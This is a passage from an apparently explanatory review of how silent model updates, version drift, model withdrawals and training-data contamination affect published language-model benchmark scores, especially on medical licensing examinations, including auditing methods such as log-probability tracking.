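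OpenAI says that snapshots let users "lock in a specific version of the model". The API offered a dated name for GPT-5, "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists only one name, "gpt-6-astra", with no date.

Anthropic's promise is more detailed. The company says it never updates the weights or configuration behind an existing snapshot name, but it may change the request router, the safety classifiers (a kind of filter) and the sampling logic. These changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour, so a snapshot's answers can change even if its weights stay the same.

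### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall measured how much companies disclose about such changes. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions, such as whether users can pin an exact version and whether the change log covers changes in behaviour as well as new releases. They applied it to nine companies that serve their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21.

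One rater answered the questions using public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access. The rater recorded the source, date and exact passage behind each score, in more than 270 entries. Where current web pages weren't enough, the rater used archived ones from up to a year earlier. When all nine companies scored zero on a question, the researchers looked for counterexamples before accepting the result.

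The average score was 16.4 points out of a possible 37. OpenAI had the most points, 23, and Meta the fewest, 8. For anyone hoping to repeat a test, the individual counts are more useful:

| What an outsider can find | Companies |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A public change log | 8 of 9 |
| Documentation of names that users can pin | 5 of 9 |
| A central list of the snapshot that each alias means | 2 of 9 |
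| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way to verify that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |
| The dated snapshot behind the company's chatbot | 0 of 7 |

Anthropic names the snapshot in its safety evaluation but meets the criterion only partly, because some of its figures are the highest values across several internal versions. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but the API uses other names, and the report does not state which dated snapshot produced each result.

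No company lets outsiders verify that the model it serves is the one that was evaluated. An API usually returns a model name with each answer, and researchers can record it, but the name is the company's own statement, and they cannot check it against the weights, system prompt or filters.

Fully verifying which model generated an answer would be difficult. Chauvin and colleagues mention a method that proves this mathematically, but each proof takes several minutes even for a fairly small model. Faster methods need the company's cooperation. Better version labels are easier to provide. For example, the hosting service Replicate identifies each deployment by a content hash, a code computed from the content, and keeps old versions available.

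The Scorecard has weaknesses. A second author audited the evidence but did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would agree. The paper is also inconsistent about how many companies document behaviour changes in existing versions, giving both three and four. Finally, the Scorecard measures only disclosure, so a low score does not show that a company changes its models often or hides the changes.

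Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring companies to evaluate a model again after a large change in its capabilities, update its documentation after a smaller drift in behaviour, and record any change to a component, such as the system prompt or a filter, in a public log. They leave the exact thresholds open.

### Terms of service that restrict benchmarking

Outsiders can also look for changes by testing the model themselves, but a company's terms may restrict this. Abraham and Bucknall found restrictions at six of the nine companies. The clearest is in Cohere's *Terms of Use* (2022), which forbid access for monitoring the service's "availability, performance or functionality", or for any other benchmarking. Cohere (2025) repeats the ban in its API agreement. Read literally, the ban rules out both testing a model on a medical examination and checking it for silent updates.

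The other five companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI. Their terms restrict competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall counted these companies because they could apply such a clause to benchmarking. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibit reverse engineering and using the service to build a competing product, but the list of restrictions does not mention benchmarking. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* also forbids reverse engineering and, with an exception, using the model's output to develop competing models.

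The count of six probably overstates the obstacle to this kind of research, because a hospital team that publishes an examination score is not building a rival model. But companies enforce these clauses. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall recommend legal protection for people who benchmark models in good faith for academic research, auditing or governance.

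### Comparing two samples of answers

An auditor can compare a hosted open-weight model with the published weights. For a closed model, an outsider can usually compare the service's current answers only with its earlier ones, so someone must have collected those before the change.

The simplest way to tell whether a served model has changed is to rerun a benchmark, but doing this often is expensive. Chauvin and colleagues cite DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day and ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Scores can also miss a small change in the model, since nearly every answer may be marked the same as before.

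Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead compare the text of the replies. In their main experiments the auditor sends 25 prompts about ten times each and collects up to 50 tokens per reply, then does the same with the second service or on the second date. The similarity of two replies to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic is:

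D = (average similarity within sample 1) + (average similarity within sample 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples)

If nothing has changed, replies from different dates are as similar as replies from the same date, and D is close to zero. If replies match at 20 positions on average within each sample but at only 14 between the samples, D is 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12. The auditor compares this value with those that arise by chance when both samples come from the same model.

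Gao and colleagues tried the test on models that they had altered, for example by lowering the precision. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, its median detection rate was 77.4%. They then tested four of Meta's open-weight Llama models in summer 2024 at 31 endpoints, each being one model as served by one company. Replies from 11 endpoints differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. At some endpoints, the difference was larger than if the company had substituted another model. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

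### Log probability tracking

Some APIs return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the likeliest next tokens. These can reveal a change before it affects the model's choice of token. If the probability of "a" drops from 60% to 56%, the model will usually still answer "a", but the numbers have moved. Chauvin and colleagues built a test on this, called log probability tracking:

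1. Send the API the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. APIs that support this typically return between 5 and 20 of them.
2. Repeat the request N times to form the first sample, and do the same later for the second. The main experiments used N = 10.
3. Average each token's log probability within each sample. If a token is missing from a reply, use the lowest value in that reply, because the missing value cannot be higher.
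4. Calculate the average gap between the two samples.
5. Use a permutation test to find out how often chance alone would produce a gap this large.

The formula for the gap is:

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|

Here n is the number of distinct tokens in the two samples, and āᵢ⁽¹⁾ and āᵢ⁽²⁾ are the average log probabilities of token i in the first and second sample. Suppose there are three tokens, with averages of −0.51, −1.20 and −3.00 in the first sample and −0.58, −1.10 and −3.13 in the second. The absolute differences are 0.07, 0.10 and 0.13, so S is 0.10.

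Log probabilities fluctuate even when the model stays the same, partly because of the batch effects described earlier, so S is almost never exactly zero. For the permutation test, the auditor pools all 20 replies, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of ten and recalculates S. If 6 of 1,000 random splits give an S of 0.10 or more, the p-value is 0.006. This is below the usual 5% threshold, so the auditor concludes that something has changed.

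A one-letter prompt is enough to detect a change because most modifications, such as further training or lower precision, affect nearly all of a model's weights. A model that a company has retrained on programming questions will also respond slightly differently to the prompt "x". In the experiments, the longest prompt, at 33 tokens, was only about one percentage point better at detecting changes than the shortest.

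### Cost and accuracy compared

To compare the methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models by training them a little further, removing some of the weights or adding random noise. For the benchmark method, they used 100 multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra.

Accuracy here is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a test gives a higher value for a randomly chosen altered model than for an unaltered one. A coin flip would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1. The costs are for sending each method's prompts once an hour for a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

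| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning 100 benchmark questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |

Log probability tracking cost about a thousandth as much as model equality testing and was clearly more accurate. Its overall advantage in accuracy over the benchmark is less certain, because the intervals overlap, but it was much better at detecting the smallest changes. It reached an AUC of 0.9 when about one weight in a thousand was removed, while the benchmark reached it at one in sixteen and model equality testing at half.

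Many of these alterations were far subtler than those Gao and colleagues had used, which helps explain why their method did poorly. All five models were also small, with at most 8 billion weights, so the comparison does not show how accurate each method would be on a large commercial model.

### What the monitoring found

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten companies every hour for more than four months in 2025. They could not know when a model had really changed, so they set a strict rule. They compared each day's 24 replies with the previous day's and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7.

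The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which several companies may host, each with its own software and precision. Two of the changes appeared on both the free and paid versions of an endpoint, so the number of separate changes is slightly lower. When they asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly.

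The team found no changes on the 19 endpoints that OpenAI served itself. Of the three suspected changes on closed models, one was at xAI, on Grok 4, and two were at Microsoft's Azure. One of the suspected Azure changes was on GPT-4o, but the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o served by OpenAI showed no change between June and December 2025.

These results are evidence against researchers' common suspicion that companies keep altering pinned commercial snapshots, at least for large changes at OpenAI in 2025. Over a combined 6.9 years of observation, the 19 endpoints would have had about six changes at the average rate for all 189 endpoints, 0.86 a year. If changes at different endpoints are independent, finding none makes a true rate above 0.43 a year unlikely, or about one large change per endpoint every two years and four months.

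Huang and colleagues attributed differing answers from a pinned GPT-3.5 snapshot to changes in the model. The monitoring results give another reason to suspect ordinary run-to-run variation instead, but they cannot settle the matter because the monitoring took place two years later. The strict rule could also have missed smaller changes. Researchers who use an open-weight model through a hosting service instead of running a private copy may see more changes than they would with a closed model from its developer.

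### Models that return only text

Log probability tracking works only if the API returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 companies, 164 (23%) of the 710 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach returned them. Companies have a reason to withhold them, because outsiders have used them to work out confidential details of a model's design. OpenAI does not return them for GPT-6 Astra. A company could also evade the test by recognizing the request for "x" and always returning the same numbers, although this would risk inconsistencies elsewhere and damage to its reputation.

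Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues developed a method that needs only the model's text output. They send many random inputs to the model three times each at the lowest temperature, and keep those whose first output token varies. For these "border inputs", two or more tokens have almost the same score, so even a tiny change in the model can make one of them appear nearly every time. A later shift in how often each token appears suggests that the model has changed. For most of the commercial services tested, finding such inputs took fewer than 1,500 requests. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods, but it relies on a low temperature, which GPT-6 Astra does not let users set.

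A third approach works at ordinary temperature settings. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they pick most often. The auditor asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the picks with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted source. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models in the cost analysis, and more than 99.5% of the decisions were correct.

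Model equality testing is mainly meant to catch resellers that substitute a cheaper model, which is a risk for researchers who reach closed models through a third party. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used it on three unofficial resellers. At one of them, the models sold as "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" gave answers to mathematics and science questions that were statistically different from those of OpenAI's own service.

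### What a detected change means for an examination score

None of these tests can determine what changed, because new weights, a new system prompt and new hardware can all raise the same alarm. Miao and colleagues left DeepSeek's model in place and changed only the instructions around it, for example by asking for answers in lower case, and their test still raised an alarm in at least 99% of audits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less sensitive, and minor changes such as a neutral system prompt raised an alarm in at most 31% of audits.

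A detected change also might not affect an exam score. Log probability tracking can detect a single step of further training, which may not change any answer on a 400-item exam. One of the 37 suspected changes was probably just a new way of converting tokens into text, because the probabilities stayed the same.

Chauvin and colleagues' test can also miss real changes. They acknowledge that it would not detect a company shortening a model's replies without altering the first token. It might likewise miss a reduction in how long a model reasons. That could matter a great deal on medical exams, since GLM-5.1 scored 25 points lower on the Japanese exam with reasoning turned off.

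For this reason, Chauvin and colleagues recommend their test as a cheap alarm that prompts a fuller investigation. If the alarm goes off partway through an examination, a researcher can stop, ask the model the earlier questions again several times, and compare the new answers with the stored ones item by item.

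## What version changes and withdrawals do to published results

A published score describes one version of a model, but many readers take it to describe the product they can use today. How far this misleads them depends on version drift, meaning any change over time in the answers given under the same model or product name, whether or not the company announced it. The best-known measurement of drift is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). It tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the two models then behind ChatGPT, on eight sets of tasks, including medical licensing questions.

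### GPT-4 on American licensing questions

One of the eight sets consisted of USMLE questions. The researchers used a temperature of 0.1 and asked the models to reason step by step. The March version of GPT-4 answered 86.6% of the questions correctly and the June version 82.4%. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points. The share of answers that changed between versions was much larger, at 12.2% for GPT-4 and 27.9% for GPT-3.5.

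A figure caption in the same paper gives GPT-4's drop as 4.5%, but the two scores differ by 4.2 percentage points, a relative fall of 4.8%. The 4.2-point figure is safer because it follows directly from the two accuracies.

The totals and the share of changed answers together limit what can have happened to individual items. Let w be the percentage of items that went from right to wrong, r the percentage that went from wrong to right, and s the percentage on which GPT-4 switched from one wrong choice to another. Then:

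w − r = 4.2

w + r + s = 12.2

If GPT-4 never switched between wrong choices (s = 0), it got 8.2% of items newly wrong (w) and 4.0% newly right (r). These are the largest possible values, because every switch between wrong choices counts towards the 12.2% of answers that changed without affecting the score. At the other extreme, GPT-4 could have got no new items right, lost 4.2% and switched between wrong choices on 8.0%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the June versions corrected some old errors and made new ones. That is very likely, but the percentages alone do not prove it for GPT-4. Proving it requires the model's recorded answer to each question.

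By the same calculation, up to about 14% of GPT-3.5's answers could have changed from right to wrong, and about as many from wrong to right, while its score barely moved. A new version can therefore overturn a study's detailed findings without much effect on the overall score. Findings such as a list of the model's weak specialties, or a count of its prohibited choices on the Japanese examination, are vulnerable because they depend on a small number of items.

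### Testing two versions on the same items

When two versions have answered the same items, a researcher can compare them with McNemar's test, which uses only the items that one version got right and the other got wrong.

Suppose nothing has changed, and the model has probability p of getting a certain item right on any run. The chance that it is right the first time and wrong the second is p(1 − p). The chance of the reverse is (1 − p)p, which is the same. Gains and losses should therefore balance, apart from chance, as heads and tails do. If b items went from right to wrong and c went from wrong to right, the test statistic is:

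χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if the model had not changed.

On a 400-item examination, GPT-4 would lose at most about 33 items and gain at most about 16. With those numbers, the paired test statistic is 17²/49, or 5.9, and the p-value is about 0.015. A researcher who had only the two totals would have to treat them as scores on separate sets of questions, and would get a p-value of about 0.10. The paired test is more sensitive because it removes the effect of differences in difficulty between items.

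Using the largest possible losses and gains is also the cautious choice. If GPT-4 had lost 17 items and gained none, the p-value would be about 1 in 65,000. With the percentages Chen and colleagues report, any set of at least roughly 270 questions would give a significant result even in the least favourable case. GPT-3.5's drop would not be significant. On 400 items, it might have lost 57 and gained 54, for a statistic of 0.08.

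McNemar's test, however, cannot detect changes that cancel out. If a new version corrects 50 of the old version's wrong answers but gets 50 other items wrong that the old version got right, the test statistic is zero, although the model has clearly changed. To detect such a change, a researcher needs to know how often two runs of the same version give different answers. Chen and colleagues measured this on a survey of opinions. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's opinions changed, but two runs of the March version disagreed on only 2.8% of questions and two runs of the June version on 7.0%. They report no such baseline for the licensing questions.

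The nearest substitute is a test from the same spring on China's licensing examination. Ming, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Influence of Model Evolution and System Roles on ChatGPT’s Performance*, asked each of 600 questions at least twice. GPT-4 switched between right and wrong on 9% of them and GPT-3.5 on 19.5%. Ming, Guo and colleagues used ChatGPT's default temperature, which they put at about 0.7, so their models probably varied more than Chen and colleagues' models did. Even so, ordinary run-to-run variation may explain a fair part of the 12.2% and the 27.9%.

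GPT-3.5's score in the Chinese test also fell from 54.0% on the first attempt to 50.5% on the second, although the version had not changed (McNemar's test, p = 0.052). This drop is almost as large as GPT-4's on the American questions, so one run on each of two dates is weak evidence of drift, even when the p-value is below 0.05.

### What had changed between March and June

Chen and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 18 July 2023, and some news reports took it as proof that ChatGPT was getting worse. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) disputed that interpretation. They were responding to the first version, which had four tasks and no medical questions, but their objections also apply to the medical results.

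They pointed out that OpenAI offered the March and June versions as separate snapshots. A researcher who had pinned the March snapshot would still have been using it in June, so the paper compares two labelled versions and does not reveal a silent update. This is correct, and it limits what the results show about companies' honesty. It matters less for readers of published scores, because the alias "gpt-4" later pointed to the June snapshot, and a reader who sees only "GPT-4" in a paper cannot tell from that name which version was tested.

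Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection was that a model's behaviour can change while its capabilities stay the same. In their account, a model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and the company doesn't repeat. The company then adjusts the model's behaviour through fine-tuning, which is cheaper and happens regularly. A fine-tuned model may still have an ability but stop displaying it, at least in response to a particular prompt.

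The first version of the paper tested whether the models could identify prime numbers, using 500 numbers that were all prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% for the March version to 2.4% for the June version, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 numbers that were not prime and found the reverse, because the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". In their view, neither version could do the task, and only the default guess had changed.

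Chen and colleagues' final version uses 500 primes and 500 other numbers. GPT-4's accuracy still falls, from 84.0% to 51.1%, so the March version was doing better than guessing on this set. The choice of numbers probably explains the disagreement. Chen and colleagues drew their non-primes at random, so most were multiples of 2, 3 or 5 and easy to rule out, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any number with a factor below 30.

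The final paper supports the critics on programming problems. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version, mainly because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. With the extra text removed, the June version solved 70% of the problems and the March version 52%. A marking program that accepts only exact matches could also show a false decline on a medical examination.

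GPT-4's 4.2-point drop on the licensing questions may also reflect a change in behaviour. The June version's replies were much shorter, and in the paper's printed example the model ignored the instruction to reason step by step. On the prime-number questions, that instruction raised the March version's accuracy by 24.4 points and the June version's by 0.1. Chen and colleagues do not report the same comparison for the medical questions, so it is unclear whether another prompt would have prevented the drop.

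The distinction between capability and behaviour helps someone who wants to know what a model can do, but it is less help to someone who repeats a published test with the same prompt and gets a different score. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that changes in behaviour can break products built on a model, and that OpenAI's practice of keeping snapshots for only a few months makes reproducible research hard.

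Chen and colleagues conclude that users should monitor models continuously. Outsiders do not know when or how a company will update a model, and an update that improves one ability can damage another. GPT-4, for example, got worse on the licensing questions but slightly better on visual puzzles. OpenAI acknowledged in July 2023 that performance might get worse on some tasks even though most of its measures had improved. A company's report of general progress therefore does not show that an old examination score applies to a new version, so someone has to run the examination again.

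### Later retests

Few of the later retests separate the effect of a version change from the other things that can affect an answer. *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* (2026) tracked GPT-4's performance on mock papers for the UK's licensing assessment. The researchers used the ordinary chat product because clinicians and students use it, and they asked each question once. Web browsing was on, and the mock papers are free to read online. A higher score later could therefore come from a better model, an answer found on the web or chance.

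*Temporal Reproducibility of Fracture Interpretation in Forensic Radiography* (2026), a study outside examinations, gave several models the same X-rays in mid-December 2025 and again in mid-January 2026, an interval chosen to allow time for a company to update a chat product without notice. This design reflects what an ordinary user would experience, but a changed answer could result from either an update or run-to-run variation.

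The longest series comes from materials science. In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) had GPT models predict the same electrical property of the same compounds at several points over 18 months, with ten runs each time. The models' prediction error differed from its average by up to 9% for GPT-4, 19% for GPT-3.5 and 43% for GPT-4o. These percentages cannot be converted into examination points, and the largest deviation tends to grow with the number of dates tested.

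Venugopal and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's jump to an API change on 20 November 2024, which they call undocumented. OpenAI has a GPT-4o snapshot with that date in its name, so the jump may have come from a switch between named versions. If so, pinning the earlier snapshot would have prevented it.

Comparing scores from separate studies is even less reliable. Ming and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 scored between 36.5% and 47% on the Chinese examinations of 2020 to 2022 in an earlier team's study, but 54% on the 2022 examination in their own. They suggest that the earlier team tested the model too soon after its release. They may be right, but the two studies shared only some of their questions and may also have used different prompts.

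### Reviews that pool results

The largest systematic review on this subject is *Performance of ChatGPT Across Different Versions in Medical Licensing Examinations Worldwide* (Liu, Okuhara and colleagues, 2024), which carries out the plan described earlier. It covers 45 studies from 17 countries and regions. Pooled accuracy was 81% for GPT-4 (29 studies) and 58% for GPT-3.5 (25 studies).

Two earlier reviews pooled every version of ChatGPT and got averages of 61% and 56%. Such averages depend on how many of the included studies used each model. GPT-3.5 scored 58% and GPT-4 scored 81%, so a different mix of studies could produce almost any average in between. Liu and colleagues were right to separate the two models, and the gap between them is the most secure finding in the review.

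GPT-4's scores varied widely between studies. It scored 52% on a Korean examination and 100% on a set of 20 British questions. The review reports an I² of 93%, which means that about 93% of the variation between the studies' results reflects real differences between them rather than chance in which questions each one used. The 95% confidence interval of 78% to 84% applies only to the average across all 29 studies. Its width implies a standard deviation between studies of roughly 8 points, so GPT-4's score on another examination could easily be anywhere from the mid-60s to the mid-90s.

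The label "GPT-4" covers several versions of the model. OpenAI's list of retired models includes at least four GPT-4 snapshots dated before the review's search ended in March 2024, and ChatGPT had its own sequence of versions. More than half of the 45 studies did not give exact test dates, so readers often can't tell which version produced a result.

Liu and colleagues report that test dates did not significantly affect performance. They compared studies at low risk of problems with timing, where GPT-4 scored 83%, with studies where that risk was high or unclear, where it scored 80%. Because they did not compare early tests with late ones, this is little evidence about drift. Other differences between studies are also large enough to hide a change of four points. GPT-4 averaged 85% in studies that gave it introductory instructions and 79% in those that didn't, and 86% on examinations from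 English-speaking countries compared with 80% elsewhere.

The abstract states that GPT-4 passed in 26 of 29 cases, but the results section lists 17 studies that reported a pass and 9 that reported "satisfactory performance". Pass marks also differ between countries and change from year to year, so a count of passes mixes different standards even when every study reports a pass.

### When the model is gone

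Researchers can at least retest a version that is still available. None of the models in the 2023 Japanese study is. Kasai and colleagues tested what OpenAI offered on 31 March 2023, and the shutdown dates come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* page:

| Model in the Japanese study | Likely snapshot | Shutdown | Time since the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | text-davinci-003 | 4 January 2024 | 9 months |
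| ChatGPT | gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | 13 September 2024 | 17 months |
| GPT-4 | gpt-4-0314 | 26 March 2026 | Almost 3 years |

Chen and colleagues used the June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI also withdrew that GPT-3.5 snapshot in September 2024, and set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the GPT-4 snapshot. The aliases "gpt-4" and "gpt-3.5-turbo" were due to close on the same day, so programs that used only these general names would stop working too.

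Withdrawing a model prevents new experiments on it as well as exact repeats. GPT-4 passed the general section of the 2023 Japanese examination by one point, and a few more runs would have shown whether that was luck. Researchers can no longer use the standard API to do those runs, try a better prompt or give the same model a newer examination. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, cites two researchers who could not resubmit the prompts from their own published study after OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003.

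The models behind some newer results are also about to be withdrawn. OpenAI scheduled o1, which had the top MedQA score in the Vals AI ranking, to shut down in October 2026. It will shut down the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, and its remaining GPT-4o snapshots and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. GPT-5 and GPT-4o were in the Brazilian study of repeated runs, which came out this year.

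OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, unless safety or legal compliance requires less. It gave only three months' notice of the January shutdown of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown through the sales department, but OpenAI does not guarantee this.

OpenAI gave the shortest notice in March 2023, when it announced on a Monday that it would end support for its programming model Codex by Thursday. About a hundred academic papers had used Codex, according to AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*. *Opening up ChatGPT* (2023), a survey of how open various chatbots are, cited the episode as a reason not to rely on proprietary systems.

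Other companies' software can also keep showing a model's name after the model is withdrawn. OpenAI shut down gpt-4-0314 and several other GPT-4 snapshots on 26 March 2026. Make, a service for connecting apps and AI models into automated workflows, told customers in *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026* that their workflows would continue without interruption. Make would send the requests to GPT-4.1, although the menu might still display the old name.

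This is convenient for a business, and Make announced it openly, but an error message would have been safer for researchers. Someone who missed the notice could rerun the Japanese examination under the name gpt-4-0314, get GPT-4.1's answers and publish the difference as drift or as a failed replication.

### Open-weight models and the case for testing closed ones

One response is to stop using closed models for this kind of research. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) argues for this. Researchers who test a model usually want to draw conclusions about how it will behave next time, which assumes that its name will still refer to the same system. With a closed model it may not, so the findings reliably apply only to the runs the researchers carried out. A stored copy of an open-weight model remains the same system.

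Michaelov and colleagues say three things would largely solve the problem for closed models: a choice of exact version, a commitment to keep old versions available for a reasonable period, and some assurance that the company is honouring both. They know of no company that provides all three. Pinned snapshots partly meet the first condition, but OpenAI's shutdown dates show that the industry is far from meeting the second. They advise researchers to use an open-weight model wherever possible, and would let reviewers reject a paper that uses a closed model unless it justifies the choice and limits its conclusions.

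In 2023, the language researcher Anna Rogers proposed a milder rule, that reviewers should not require a comparison with any model that is not open and reasonably reproducible (quoted in Willison, 2023). Authors could still test GPT-4 under this rule, but reviewers could not require them to. The guidance for reviewers at ACL Rolling Review, a peer-review system for research on language processing, now includes a similar rule.

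Open weights help only people who keep a copy and can run it. Sarkar measured how consistently models on one commercial service for open models could describe the structure of a prompt, and took his last measurement on 11 June 2026. The service began withdrawing the models five days later. When he checked all fifteen models named in the study on 17 August, it had withdrawn ten, including four of the eight in his main results.

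Michaelov and colleagues suggest hosting services as an affordable option for researchers without their own hardware, and write that these services solve the problem of changing versions. Sarkar's experience contradicts this, as does the monitoring by Chauvin and colleagues, who found nearly all of their suspected changes on open-weight models. Unlike GPT-4, an open-weight model may still be available for download after a hosting service drops it. But one of the models on Sarkar's list has 675 billion parameters, and few medical researchers have the equipment to run it.

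Researchers who test closed models reply that people use them. A medical student who asks ChatGPT about a drug dose gets the answer of OpenAI's current product, with its system prompt, filters and web search. Testing another model on a university's server cannot show how good that answer is. Michaelov and colleagues largely accept this. They say that research on how AI affects people should generally study the systems people use, and that a harmful behaviour is worth reporting even if it appears in only one version.

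They also accept closed models for existence proofs, which show that something is possible. For example, GPT-4's results in Japan established that by March 2023 a language model could reach the pass marks of a national medical examination in Japanese, and this remains true after the model's withdrawal. The claim that "GPT-4 passes the Japanese examination" is different, because it implies that a new test would give the same result.

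The reply therefore justifies testing closed products, but not treating their scores as lasting. If researchers test ChatGPT because people use it now, the result loses its main purpose when OpenAI replaces the model, and somebody needs to repeat the test. Researchers studying how prompts, languages or question types affect examination scores don't have this reason to use a closed model. Closed models' higher scores are also a weaker reason to use them than in 2023, since the open-weight Kimi K2.6 came close to the best closed models on the 2026 Japanese examination.

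A score from a fixed version can still be in doubt, because the training data may be secret. Michaelov and colleagues recommend models whose developers also release the data, such as OLMo and Pythia, when these are good enough for the task.

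## How examination questions reach training data and raise scores

Companies train language models largely on text that automated programs, called crawlers, collect from the web. Many web pages contain examination questions, so a company can train a model on those questions without intending to.

### Official papers, books and datasets

Japan's health ministry publishes the questions and the answers in separate PDF files. A model trained on both would have to connect an item in one file with a letter in the other, which is hard to learn from a single reading. Datasets made for testing models put each question and its answer together, which makes the answers easier to learn. *JMed48k* converted the ministry's files for 2005 to 2025 into 48,862 records, matched each question with its official answer and released the collection. Kasai and colleagues had already posted their six years of questions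 and answers on the code-sharing site GitHub.

Preparation books and commercial question banks print questions with answers and explanations, and some of this material reaches the open web. MedBullets, an American question bank, posted 308 practice questions in the style of USMLE Steps 2 and 3 on Twitter/X between April 2022 and December 2023, according to *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026). Researchers later turned these questions into a test set. Students also copy questions into forums and flash cards. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traced leaked questions from general test sets to online quizzes that reused them, and to blogs and research papers that quoted them as examples.

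A question can also leak in another language. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) describes models trained on test questions translated into seven languages, including Japanese and Korean. A company that searches its data for the original wording will miss these translations. *CleanScore* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which rephrased and translated questions got past this kind of filter. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on them matched far larger models.

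### Questions typed into chat products

Researchers can leak an examination by testing a model on it, depending on the service they use. Since 1 March 2023, OpenAI's policy has been not to train on text sent through its API unless the customer opts in. The Japanese test took place four weeks later, so under that policy it should not have added questions to the training data of later models. OpenAI may train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out, so early studies that pasted questions into ChatGPT could have leaked them.

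In 2025, Anthropic began training on consumers' chats if they allow it, but its commercial terms rule out training on customers' content. Google's terms for the Gemini API allow it to use text from the free tier to improve its products, but not text from paying customers. A researcher who pastes in a whole exam paper usually reveals only the questions, but telling the model which answers were wrong also reveals part of the answer key.

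*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical safety based on consultations between doctors, asked the makers of clinical search tools for access that stored no data, to keep its unpublished cases private. Outsiders cannot check whether companies keep a promise not to store data.

### Examinations behind a paywall or under copyright

Some examining bodies restrict access to their questions. For *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), Nori, King and colleagues bought official USMLE practice materials from the National Board of Medical Examiners: 2,173 self-assessment questions and a 376-question sample exam. They thought it unlikely that GPT-4 had trained on this material, partly because it was behind a paywall. The paywall argument is weak for the sample exam, because the USMLE programme also offers it free on its website.

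A paywall seems to keep only some examination questions out of training data. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a test on 1,080 questions from the Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program (MKSAP), which the American College of Physicians sells to doctors. OpenAI searched GPT-4's training data for these questions and found matches for 18.5%. Some matches may be false, because OpenAI removed spaces and symbols, took three random 50-character stretches from each question, and counted a match if any of them appeared in the data. The stock phrase "Which of the following is the most appropriate next step in management?" has 59 letters, so it could produce a match by itself.

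Copyright does not keep questions off the web either. Korea's licensing questions are copyrighted, yet researchers have collected them in the KorMedMCQA dataset. MedMCQA contains questions from India's medical entrance examinations. Its organisers keep the test answers private and score models through a leaderboard, but researchers who want to do their own scoring, including Nananukul and Kejriwal, use the validation portion, whose answers are public.

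*PersianMedQA* (2025) presents a set of questions from Iran's residency examinations. The paper argues that the questions are unlikely to have leaked into training data because they came as PDFs and not from websites that are easy to crawl. It also reports a web search for fewer than 50 of the questions, which found few exact copies. However, the Japanese datasets show that the PDF format offers little protection, and the sample is small. Even if the search had found none of 49 questions, as many as 6% of the full set could still have been online.

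### Four kinds of exposure

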